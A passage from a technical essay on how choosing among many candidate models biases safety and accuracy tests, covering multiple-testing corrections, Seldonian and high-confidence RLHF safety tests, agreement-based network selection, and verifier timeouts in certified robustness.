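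One explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that the models resemble one another. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong on the same image. If the models made their mistakes independently, this would happen for 62 per cent of images on average, but it happened for 85 per cent. Similar models tend to get lucky scores together, so testing many of them offers fewer chances of an unusually lucky one. By the ordinary calculation, a developer could test about 257,000 models with the average accuracy of 75.6 per cent on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still be 95 per cent confident that every score is within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. Both figures assume that nobody chose the models adaptively.

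Hardt and Recht add that researchers tend to publish only models that clearly beat the previous best, so most scores never influence anyone else's work. The Ladder algorithm makes this habit a rule for competitions. It announces a new score only if that score beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The error in the announced best score then grows only with the logarithm of k, even when competitors adapt.

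This is only partly reassuring for a developer who screens policies for safety. Similarity between candidates does help, because if the 100 policies in the opening example were identical and took the same 300 test episodes, they would all pass or all fail, and the chance that any passed would again be 4.9 per cent. Checkpoints from one training run, like those in the Turtlebot pool, are somewhere between identical and independent. But the ImageNet results concern average accuracy to within one percentage point, which is the difference between a policy that never fails and one that fails once in a hundred episodes. So a test set can still be good enough to rank classifiers long after it has stopped being useful for ruling out rare failures.

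### One candidate and one safety test

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing on some of the data and testing the chosen model once on the rest. Seldonian algorithms build this into training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, introduced the idea and named it after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure g of bad behaviour, with g ≤ 0 meaning acceptable, and a tolerated error probability δ. The algorithm a, given random data D, must satisfy

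Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

This condition applies to the algorithm, not to any particular model it produces. Over many runs, each on newly drawn data, at most a fraction δ may end with an unacceptable model.

Thomas and colleagues applied the idea to insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm tried to improve an existing treatment policy, and g measured whether a new policy would make dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard learning algorithm often proposed policies that made it more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm proposed none in 200 trials, and it could safely improve the treatment with three to six months of data. When it had too little evidence for a change, it kept the original policy.

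Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) describe the most detailed recent example, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The researchers first train two scoring models on human judgements, one to rate how helpful an answer is and one to rate how harmful it is. The harmfulness rating is called the answer's cost. They then split the prompts into two sets.

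The algorithm uses the first set to train a candidate that is as helpful as possible while keeping its estimated cost below a limit. It evaluates many intermediate models on this set during training, so the winner's curse makes the candidate look safer than it is. Chittepu and colleagues compensate by adding a large safety margin to the estimated cost. This makes the candidate more likely to pass the later test, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the margin.

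The safety test then runs the finished candidate on the second set. If the limit is zero and the candidate's answers to m prompts have average cost c̄ and standard deviation s, the test calculates an upper bound

U = c̄ + t·s/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 10 per cent and large m. If U ≤ 0, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". For example, an average cost of −0.10 with a standard deviation of 2 gives U ≈ −0.02 with 1,000 prompts, so the candidate passes. With 400 prompts, the same average gives U ≈ +0.03 and the algorithm returns nothing. The second candidate may be just as safe as the first, but there is too little data to establish it.

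The guarantee holds because the algorithm can return an unsafe model only if the model's true average cost is above zero while U is at or below zero. The true cost is then greater than U, and U is constructed so that this happens with probability at most δ. The construction requires the test prompts to be independent of the candidate, which they are because the algorithm did not use them to train or choose it. As in the earlier example of 100 bad policies, δ bounds the probability that a run returns an unsafe model, not the probability that a returned model is unsafe. If training only ever produced unsafe candidates, all the returned models would be unsafe, but the algorithm would return one in at most a fraction δ of runs.

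Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times with δ = 10 per cent, and none of the models it returned was unsafe on a large held-out set. This is modest evidence, because zero failures in 30 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and these trials resampled the same data. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In a second experiment, they tightened the safety limit in five steps. Safe RLHF, an older method without a safety test, produced unsafe models at the two strictest limits, while the new method met all five, but they ran each setting only once.

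The guarantee also covers less than "safe" suggests. It limits only the average cost, so a model can pass while giving some harmful answers. It also depends on the cost model's ratings being correct and on users sending the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues say this last assumption may fail when users rephrase a request to avoid detection.

### After "no solution found"

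The Seldonian guarantee covers one candidate tested once. A developer who has spent weeks on training and gets "no solution found" will want to change a setting, train another candidate and test again. If that candidate also fails, the developer will train and test a third.

Suppose a developer tests up to 20 unsafe candidates, stopping at the first pass, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. This is a worst case, because only a candidate just over the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and a clearly dangerous one has a much smaller chance. But a developer who keeps making small corrections to a failed candidate is quite likely to produce candidates just over the limit.

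Retests on the same data are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance that a bad candidate passes. If twenty candidates are nearly identical, the chance that at least one passes is only slightly higher than for a single candidate. But a developer who reads the individual results can train the next candidate to answer well on exactly the prompts the last one failed. That candidate may be almost certain to pass, however it behaves on other prompts.

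Using fresh test data for every attempt removes the second danger. Before reusable holdouts, according to Dwork and colleagues, this was the only known safe approach when a later test depended on the results of earlier ones. But it does not remove the first danger. Twenty tests on 20 fresh data sets are independent, so an unsafe candidate still passes 64 per cent of the time. The developer also has to make each test stricter.

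The simplest way to preserve the guarantee across many candidates is to divide the total error rate by the number of candidates, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. With 20 candidates and a total error rate of 5 per cent, each test is allowed an error rate of 0.25 per cent, so the chance of any false pass is at most 20 × 0.25 = 5 per cent. A developer who doesn't know how many attempts they will need can allow 2.5 per cent for the first, 1.25 per cent for the second, and keep halving the rate, because these rates never add up to more than 5 per cent.

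Dividing the error rate can even make it safe to reuse the same data, if the developer learns only whether each candidate passed or failed. This follows from the counting argument about trees. A developer who stops at the first pass has seen only failures before each new attempt, so the tree has a single path. The tenth candidate is the one they would train after nine failures, whatever the test data contained. The candidates are therefore independent of the data, and the ordinary correction holds. If the developer also sees the scores, the tree branches n + 1 ways at every test and the argument no longer works. Dwork and colleagues use the same kind of counting in a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which gives yes-or-no answers and limits how many of them may report a problem.

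### What the remedies cost

In the opening example, a developer with a single policy needs 299 clean episodes to exclude a failure rate of 1 per cent at a 5 per cent error rate. With 100 policies and the error rate divided among them, each policy needs 757 clean episodes, only about two and a half times as many, because the number required per policy grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the developer has to test every policy, which could take up to 75,700 episodes in total.

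Testing in two stages takes fewer episodes. The developer screens all 100 policies on 300 episodes each, picks one survivor by any rule, and runs it through 299 new episodes. The total is at most 30,299 episodes. The error rate is again 5 per cent, because the survivor is a single policy chosen before the final test. But if it fails that test, the developer must accept the result and has no policy to deploy, even though another survivor might have been good.

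*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) studies decisions such as whom to show an advertisement or refer for treatment. Each policy treats everyone whose score is above a cutoff, and a new cutoff may replace the current one only if it is better with high confidence. Calculating a confidence bound for every possible cutoff on all the data, and then picking one that looks good, pushes the error rate far above the intended level. Testing only one cutoff on separate data controls the error rate, but when the data are noisy that cutoff often fails the test and the current one stays in place. Cho and colleagues therefore use a small part of the data to choose several cutoffs and test them jointly on the rest. Neighbouring cutoffs treat nearly the same people, so their results are correlated, and a joint test that accounts for this can be less strict than one that divides the allowed error rate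 equally among the cutoffs. The joint test's guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples.

Joint testing is harder when the relevant cases are scarce, as they can be in medicine. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, consider policies that use an image classifier's output to recommend an action, such as routine follow-up or an urgent referral. They want to certify that a policy rarely recommends a harmful action for a severe case, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. They generate a family of policies on one part of the data, fix it, and test every policy on other parts, dividing the allowed error rate among the tests. Because the tests cover the whole family, they can then choose any policy that passes, including the one that looks best on the test data. Adding policies after seeing which ones failed would require a new argument that the guarantee still holds.

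Li and Yu had 366 severe cases in their chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and other lung conditions. Certifying a harmful-action rate below 1 per cent would have required 459 error-free severe cases for a single policy and 1,233 for the full family. These numbers imply a family of about 2,400 policies, so choosing among that many less than triples the requirement. Both requirements exceeded the 366 cases available, and at 1 per cent the method certified nothing on any of the three data sets. At 5 per cent the full family needed only 242 error-free cases, and the method certified a policy for the X-rays.

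The bounds are looser for small groups. In a collection of skin images, Li and Yu had only 42 test cases of squamous-cell carcinoma. The selected policy made no harmful recommendation for any of them, but with the divided error rate, the upper bound on the rate of harmful recommendations was still 21.6 per cent. The policy therefore could not be certified for that group, even at a limit of 5 per cent. A developer could reduce the data needed by shrinking the family of policies before testing, but might then discard the best one.

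Sunaryono's *BRIDGE* examines the most ordinary case, a company deciding whether to update a model already in use. The usual rule is to accept any update that scores better than the old model on the validation data, even though the same data was used to choose the update. Sunaryono tested this rule on five collections of classification tasks and scored each accepted update on data not used in the decision. Between 12.5 and 25.6 per cent of accepted updates were false improvements, meaning they were no better than the old model. Most of these had shown only a small gain on the validation data. Where that gain was half a point or less, 38 to 64 per cent of accepted updates were false improvements, compared with at most 4 per cent where it was above two points.

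Sunaryono's replacement rule splits the labelled data into three parts, selects an update using two of them and tests it on the third, rotating the parts so that each is used for testing once. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a fixed margin. False improvements fell to at most 1.7 per cent of accepted updates. The rule requires no extra data, but it also rejects real improvements that are too small to establish.

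The rule has another drawback that matters more for a safety guarantee, which is that the deployed model may not be one that any round evaluated. The three rounds may select three different updates, and if the rule accepts an update, it selects again using all the data and deploys the result. Sunaryono therefore presents the bound on false improvements as a property of the procedure across many tasks. That may be enough for a company that updates hundreds of models, but it is not evidence about any particular model. A developer who needs such evidence has to set aside data for a final test of the exact model they will deploy.

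### Verifiers that sample

Some tools that developers call verifiers give statistical guarantees of this kind, because they rely on a random sample of inputs instead of a calculation that covers every input in X. α,β-CROWN and Marabou cover every input, so selection does not affect their proofs. Statistical model checking simulates a sample of a system's runs and estimates how often they go wrong. Randomised smoothing also uses sampling, to certify that small changes to an image will not change a classifier's answer. It adds random noise to the image many times and counts the answers, and its certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. The probabilistic map of unsafe regions that Marzari, Trotti and colleagues use for robot navigation also gives a statistical guarantee.

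The gradient search from the Turtlebot study fits neither description. The points it visits are not a random sample, so a pass has no known error rate that a developer could divide among candidates.

A sampling verifier can divide its error rate among many candidates with a modest increase in samples per candidate. Suppose the verifier draws random inputs from X and passes a policy if none of them violates the property. If a fraction ε of X violates it, n samples all miss the violations with probability (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1 per cent, 4,603 samples bring this down to 1 per cent. To keep the same total error rate across a million candidates, the verifier needs 18,412 samples for each. A program can easily draw four times as many random inputs, and new ones for every candidate, whereas a hospital cannot quadruple its number of severe cases on request. Multiple testing is therefore a much smaller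 problem here than with scarce test data, provided that the developer sets the error rate for the whole pool.

Extra samples cannot prove that a policy never violates the property. A policy that violates it on 0.05 per cent of X passes the 4,603-sample test about 10 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the test's standard, which only excludes fractions of 0.1 per cent or more. In a pool of 100 such policies, about ten would pass, and each of those would still violate the property on some inputs. Whether that matters depends on how often the policy meets those inputs in use, which a uniform sample from X does not measure.

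## Choosing networks that agree with one another

A formal verifier can also measure a property of each candidate, which lets a developer rank the candidates instead of passing or failing them. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir and colleagues use a verifier to choose networks for conditions that training did not cover. Developers often have no test results for such conditions, and networks that all did well in training can behave very differently in them. The method therefore selects networks only by how closely they agree with one another.

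This approach relies on what the researchers call the Karenina hypothesis, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, in which happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. There are few ways to learn a task correctly and many ways to learn it wrongly, so networks that have learned it correctly should give similar outputs even on unfamiliar inputs, while the others should differ. A network that disagrees with most of the others has therefore probably learned the task wrongly.

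### From disagreement to a score

Take two networks N1 and N2, a set of inputs Ψ, and a distance d between outputs, such as the absolute difference. The pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT) is the largest distance between their outputs on any input in Ψ:

PDT(N1, N2) = max d(N1(x), N2(x)) over all x in Ψ.

To compute the PDT, the developer joins the two networks into one that feeds the same input to both, then uses the verifier to check whether any input makes the outputs differ by at least α. Suppose the difference cannot exceed 16. The first query uses α = 8. If the verifier finds such an input, the PDT is between 8 and 16, and the next query uses 12. If it proves that there is none, the PDT is below 8, and the next query uses 4. Four queries narrow the range to a width of 1.

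A network's disagreement score is the average of its PDTs with all the other networks in the pool. In each round, the algorithm calculates these scores and removes the 25 per cent of networks that score highest. It repeats this with the remaining networks until their scores are nearly equal or it reaches a set number of rounds.

If the 25 per cent removed each round is rounded down, a pool of 16 shrinks to 12, 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and then 3, which matches the seven rounds in one of the experiments. A quarter of three rounds down to zero, so the rule removes no more networks. The number of survivors therefore gives no information about how many good networks the pool contained.

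### Results in five pools

For CartPole, Amir and colleagues trained 16 networks that differed only in their random seeds. In training, the platform ran from −2.4 to 2.4, and all 16 did well on it. Ψ covered positions beyond that range, out to 10 on either side. The algorithm kept three networks. The researchers then ran all 16 on a longer platform, shifted to one side, and counted a network as good if it earned an average reward above 250. Five were good, including the three the algorithm had kept. Only 10 of the 560 ways to pick three networks from 16 give three good ones, so random picks would have done as well 1.8 per cent of the time.

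In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on a hillside. The new setting put the flag farther up and started the car moving away from it. Twelve of the 16 networks still succeeded. The paper lists five survivors, all good, but these are the networks that survived under at least one of three removal rules. The 25 per cent rule alone left three. Three networks picked at random would all be good 39 per cent of the time, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

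Aurora, a more realistic system, sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. In training, it began by sending at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. In the new setting, it began at 2 to 8 times capacity, on a link that could store little of the excess. Seven of the 16 networks performed adequately in the new setting. The algorithm removed the other nine and kept the best of the seven. A developer choosing by training reward might have missed that network, because another had a higher training reward but did worse in the new setting.

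*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) added networks that had learned to sum two of ten input numbers. The training inputs ranged from −10 to 10, and Ψ extended to ±1,000. The researchers trained 50 networks and built a pool from the five best and five worst in the wider range. Leaving out the 40 networks in between made the task easier.

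The table shows the results of the 25 per cent rule, including those for a second Aurora pool with longer training episodes. The last column gives the chance that three networks picked at random would all be good.

| Pool | Candidates | Good in the new setting | Survivors (all good) | Chance for random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 16 | 5 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 12 | 3 | 39% |
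| Aurora, short episodes | 16 | 7 | 3 | 6.3% |
| Aurora, long episodes | 16 | 11 | 3 | 29% |
| Addition | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8.3% |

Random picks would succeed in all five pools about once in 93,000 attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The algorithm discarded some good networks, including four of the seven in the first Aurora pool, but a developer who needs only one good network can accept that. It used only the input ranges from the new setting, not rewards or correct answers. A PDT covers every input in Ψ, so it does not depend on how often each input occurs.

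Amir and colleagues also found some direct support for the hypothesis. In all five pools, among the networks that the algorithm removed, good ones disagreed with one another less than bad ones did. The average PDT between good networks was 37 to 79 per cent of the average between bad ones.

In the addition pool, the two averages were 180 and 299. If two networks differ by 180 on the same input, at least one of them is wrong by 90 or more, since there is only one correct sum. But two networks that nearly agree could both be wrong.

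### How much the verifier contributes

The verifier measured each PDT to a set precision, which was 1 for CartPole and Aurora, 0.5 for Mountain Car and 20 for addition. The only exceptions were 12 of the 24,000 Aurora queries, which timed out. A disagreement score is an average of PDTs, so it has at most the same error, however many candidates there are. Luck therefore has almost no effect on which networks are selected, unlike when they are selected by test score.

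Amir and colleagues also tried ways of estimating the PDTs that take less computation. On CartPole, a gradient search matched the verifier on 56 of the 120 pairs, underestimated the PDT on 61 and failed on three. With these values, every removal rule kept at least one bad network.

A rough estimate of agreement from random sampling was enough in some pools, while exact measurement helped in others. With 1,000 sampled inputs, the 25 per cent rule kept the same three CartPole networks as the verifier. In the addition pool, a rule that cuts the ranking at its largest gap kept exactly the five good networks. But under some rules, sampling let bad networks through in Mountain Car and the first Aurora pool.

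An exact measurement can also mislead if its formula is poorly chosen. For CartPole and Mountain Car, the distance between two networks is the smaller of two values, the largest difference on inputs where both push right and the largest on inputs where both push left. It leaves out inputs where one network pushes left and the other right, although most people would call this a disagreement.

### When wrong networks agree

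Suppose a network should output its own input x, for x from 0 to 10, but training covers only 0 to 5. Four candidates all do this perfectly in training:

- A outputs x everywhere, so it is correct.
- B outputs x up to 5, then stays at 5.
- C outputs x up to 5.2, then stays at 5.2.
- D outputs x up to 5.4, then stays at 5.4.

The largest disagreements between A and the others occur at x = 10, where they are 5, 4.8 and 4.6. B and C differ by at most 0.2, C and D by 0.2, and B and D by 0.4. The disagreement scores are therefore

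- A: (5 + 4.8 + 4.6)/3 = 4.8
- B: (5 + 0.2 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 1.87
- C: (4.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 1.73
- D: (4.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 1.73

The 25 per cent rule removes A, the only correct network. The remaining scores are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so the algorithm can stop with three networks that agree closely but are wrong by about 5 at x = 10. Every number in this calculation is exact, so a more precise verifier would give the same result.

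Correct networks do not have to be in the majority to survive, however. Suppose that m correct networks disagree with one another by g, that n wrong ones disagree with one another by b, and that each correct network disagrees with each wrong one by c. The wrong networks have the higher scores if

(n − 1)b + mc > (m − 1)g + nc.

With five correct networks that agree exactly, 11 wrong ones, and c = 5, this requires b to be above 3. A correct minority can therefore be selected if the wrong networks disagree enough with one another, as they evidently did in CartPole and the first Aurora pool.

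Amir and colleagues tested this weakness by building smaller pools from the Mountain Car networks that kept the same four bad ones but had fewer good ones. In pools with two good networks and four bad, a random survivor of the 25 per cent rule was good 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a random pick from the pool. The largest-gap rule raised this to 63 per cent, but the method no longer removed every bad network, with at least one surviving in 35 of these 66 pools.

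Language models seem to share mistakes often, though how often depends on the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that accurate models do this more. In one set of benchmarks, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent, so the vote sometimes overruled a model that was right.

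These figures come from multiple-choice questions, which offer few ways to be wrong, so they do not apply directly to a network that outputs a continuous number. But the candidates in Amir and colleagues' pools shared their training data, architecture and training algorithm, and differed only in their seeds, so they could easily have learned the same mistake.

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, explain mathematically why agreement does not require accuracy. They measure disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' outputs, and show that it equals

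2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of their average),

where each error is a mean squared error. Two models therefore agree closely whenever averaging them would barely reduce the error. At x = 10 in the example, B and C have squared errors of 25 and 23.04, and their average has 24.01. The formula gives 2 × (25 + 23.04 − 48.02) = 0.04, which is 0.2 squared. Averaging hardly helps because both are wrong in the same direction.

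They also describe a case in which training more models would mislead a developer for a long time. Suppose nearly all base models are useless and one very rare model is perfect. Two developers who each combine a modest number of base models will almost certainly miss the perfect one, so their combined models will agree but both will be poor. Accuracy improves suddenly once the pools are large enough to contain the perfect model, but the developers could not have predicted this from the earlier agreement.

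The opposite problem arises when a task has several good solutions. One robot might pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and the algorithm would count this as disagreement even if both routes were safe. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single solution and cannot guarantee that the selected networks are correct.

### Why fresh data do not cure this error

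The usual remedy for selection bias is to choose on one set of data and evaluate on another. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this can fail when the evaluation relies on a model's predictions instead of actual outcomes. The problem arises when a developer wants to know how well a new decision rule would work but only has records of outcomes under the old one.

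In the simplest example, a decision-maker chooses a dose t between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line from zero at t = 0 to a peak of 100 at t = 0.99, then falls back to zero at t = 1. The decision-maker has unlimited noiseless data, spread evenly over all doses, and fits a straight line through the origin. This model is misspecified, meaning that no slope can reproduce the true curve.

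The best-fitting line has a slope of 99.5. Its typical error is small, about 6, because it is far off only in the last hundredth of the range. But the line is highest at t = 1, so the decision-maker chooses that dose and expects a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit is zero.

A second data set does not help, because with unlimited data it produces the same line, which again predicts 99.5. In general, the expected estimate equals the true benefit plus the model's average error on the chosen actions. Separate data remove the part of that error that came from chance in the first sample, but not the part that comes from the shape of the model. The latter is the same in every sample, and choosing the highest prediction favours actions for which it is large and positive. Trying dose 1 on a few people would reveal the mistake at once.

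Bastani and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when the model can represent the truth. Suppose a person's outcome is bx regardless of where they live, where x is a personal characteristic with average zero. If nearly everyone in the data lives in town B, it is hard to tell an effect of x in both towns from an effect of x only in B. Ridge regression, a common method that keeps coefficients small, splits b evenly between the two effects. The fitted model then predicts that people with negative x would do better in town A. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average overestimate is about 0.2b, and it stays nearly the same when the model is refitted on new data.

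They also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, in a world where no assignment could raise the employment rate. The estimated gains from prediction models were still around 60 per cent. They estimated these gains with the model that had chosen the assignment, or with that model refitted on resampled training data, so the evidence about fully separate data comes from the mathematical examples.

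The bias is possible but not inevitable. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the real data behind an influential 2018 proposal for assigning refugees by algorithm. The original model predicted that employment would rise by 13.2 percentage points. An estimate based only on the actual outcomes of refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them was 14.2 points (95 per cent interval −0.4 to 28.8). On newer data, the model-based estimate was 8.4 points and the outcome-based estimate was 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7). Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original result, although the outcome-based estimates are imprecise.

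Choosing networks by agreement has the same weakness as choosing a dose from the fitted line. In the example with A, B, C and D, running the verifier again would only confirm that the networks agree, because the scores were accurate the first time. The developer could also check the survivors against four more networks trained with new seeds, but if training usually produces networks that level off near 5, the new ones will agree with B, C and D too. To find the mistake, the developer has to compare an output with the correct answer at some x well above 5.

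That requires some evidence from the new conditions, which the method was meant to do without, but it may not require much. Selecting for agreement can reduce a pool of 16 networks to three, and a developer can then run a small number of realistic trials on those three, dividing the allowed error rate among them. If all three fail in the same way, the pool shares a mistake, and the developer should look again at the networks that the algorithm removed first.

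## Undecided verdicts: choosing the classifier that is easiest to verify

In the agreement experiments, the verifier answered nearly every query within its time limit. Image classifiers are much larger, and the verifier often runs out of time on them. A developer who compares such networks by what the verifier proved has to decide how to count the unfinished queries.

Researchers usually check image classifiers for local robustness. A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. It is locally robust at a test image if the score for the correct label y stays above all the others whenever each colour value in the image changes by at most ε, called the radius. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values per image. A common radius is 2/255, which lets each value move up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to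 255.

Each test image gives a separate property to verify. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) measures it alongside standard accuracy, the share classified correctly. An image does not count as certified if the network misclassifies it, a counterexample exists, or the verifier reaches its time limit.

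Certified training shapes a network so that such proofs are easy to find. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training images. Certified training calculates bounds on the scores over the whole range around each training image, and takes the loss from the worst scores the bounds allow. The bounds usually come from interval bound propagation (IBP), the plain calculation with ranges that was too loose for |x|. Since the bounds contain every true output, this loss is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. Developers often mix the two:

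κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss from the bounds).

A larger κ puts more weight on standard accuracy, and a smaller one puts more on provability.

### One function, two verdicts

Whether a verifier can finish depends on a network's weights, not only on the function they compute. Suppose the input x lies in [0, 1] and the property is that the output stays below 0.5. One network outputs the constant 0. Another computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is also 0 everywhere, so both satisfy the property.

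Interval bounds prove the property immediately for the constant. For the difference, each ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so the computed output range is from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. The upper bound is not below 0.5, so a verifier that uses only these bounds cannot prove the property and returns "undecided", as with |x|.

A stronger verifier can still prove the property by splitting [0, 1] into smaller intervals. With halves, the upper bound on each is exactly 0.5, which is not low enough. Quarters bring it down to 0.25. The proof then needs bounds on seven regions (the whole interval, two halves and four quarters), while the constant needed only one. Straight-line bounds would again avoid the splitting.

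The same example suggests why certified training can reduce accuracy. For a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(x), with positive weights a and b, the true output is (a − b)x, but the interval bounds are −b and a. Training can narrow these bounds only by shrinking a and b, even if the two terms nearly cancel. It therefore discourages the use of large terms that offset each other, even where they would improve classification.

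In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, Li and Nguyen (2025) present ReluSplitter, a program designed to make real networks harder to verify without changing their function. In their example, a neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1), with x1 in [1, 4] and x2 in [1, 2]. The sum inside lies in [3, 7], so the neuron is always active and the verifier never has to split on it. ReluSplitter sets t = x1 + x2 − 3.5, which lies in [−1.5, 2.5], and replaces the neuron with ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), both unstable. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, a further neuron recovers the original value by adding 4.5 to the difference.

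Rewriting the networks made verification more than five times slower on average on one benchmark of networks that classify handwritten digits. On two other benchmarks, verifiers solved some of the original instances in under 120 seconds but could not solve the rewritten versions in 1,200 seconds. A developer with a 1,200-second limit would keep the original network and discard the rewritten one, even though both give the same answer for every image.

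A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. According to *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which require splitting, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all require splitting.

### CNN-7 and its wider version

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark built from networks produced by certified training. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results, which include two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255, CNN-7 and Wide CNN-7. Wide CNN-7 has the same layers as CNN-7 but twice as many filters in each convolutional layer.

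| | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Certified accuracy | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Timed out | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Ceiling, if every timeout is robust | 72.62% | 74.61% |

CNN-7's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wide network's. But the wide network's upper bound on robust accuracy is 1.99 points higher, so it may be robust on more images than CNN-7, though nobody has shown this.

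The wide network had lower certified accuracy than CNN-7 because the verifier left more of its queries unfinished. If all the timeouts were on correctly classified images, the verifier found counterexamples at similar rates for both networks, on 10.92 per cent of images with CNN-7 and 10.76 per cent with the wide network.

The wide network would overtake CNN-7 if more than 74 per cent of the timeouts were robust, assuming the same share for both networks (5.76/(14.33 − 6.58)). If all of CNN-7's timeouts are robust, at least 87 per cent of the wide network's have to be, and if none are, 41 per cent is enough. Among the correctly classified images that the verifier settled, about 85 per cent were robust for each network, and the same rate among the timeouts would put the wide network slightly ahead. But the unsettled images are the hard ones, where the scores may be close, so they could easily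 include a larger share of violations.

Timeouts matter less for the other networks in the benchmark. At radius 8/255, CNN-7 leads by 35.49 to 34.60 per cent, and about 1.3 per cent of queries timed out for each network. On TinyImageNet, the wide network has higher certified accuracy despite more timeouts.

### Rejecting or accepting what the verifier cannot settle

Certified accuracy counts a timeout as a failure. The guarantee still holds, because every image counted as certified has a proof. But a developer who picks the model with the highest certified accuracy is selecting partly for robustness and partly for how quickly the verifier finishes. The same is true of a screen with one property per model, like the one for robots, if the developer discards undecided models.

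Accepting undecided models removes this preference for easy networks but no longer guarantees that every accepted model satisfies the property. Suppose the verifier checks 100 models, proves the property for 20, refutes it for 50 and leaves 30 undecided, half of which violate it. A developer who accepts every model not refuted keeps 50, of which 15 (30 per cent) violate the property. The rule also favours networks that are hard to analyse, because a violating network passes whenever the verifier runs out of time before finding a counterexample.

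The time limit affects how strongly selection favours networks that are easy to verify. When Kaulen and colleagues compared networks of different widths and depths with a limit of 300 seconds, they warned that the short limit might favour smaller models. They also tested different limits on a single architecture. For CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds lowered the certified accuracies, but mostly the same networks ranked highest. For one training method, the cut reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. So a short limit may do little harm when the candidates are similar, but more when they differ in size.

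Candidates that differ only in their random seeds can vary widely in how often a verifier proves them robust. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until each reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. At radius 0.007, it proved robustness for an average of 54.3 per cent of the images. The standard deviation across networks was 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy.

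Most of the missing proofs were probably timeouts. Changes as small as 0.007 are unlikely to fool an accurate digit classifier often, and networks from certified training have proofs for more than 93 per cent of MNIST images at radius 0.3, which is over forty times larger. If most were timeouts, a developer who chose the seed with the most proofs would gain real proofs and lose almost no accuracy, but might not get a network that is any harder to fool.

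### What verifiability costs in accuracy

Among networks produced by certified training, the most certifiable one is often only slightly less accurate than its rivals. Kaulen and colleagues searched for training settings that no other setting beats on both standard and certified accuracy. One resulting network, trained with a method called SABR at radius 2/255, has 81.96 per cent standard accuracy and 64.11 per cent certified accuracy, while another has 80.15 and 64.44 per cent. A developer who chooses between them by certified accuracy alone loses 1.81 points of standard accuracy to gain 0.33 points of certified accuracy. The trade-off is better on TinyImageNet, where choosing the more certifiable of two SABR networks loses about 1.5 points of standard accuracy and gains about 1.5 points of certified accuracy.

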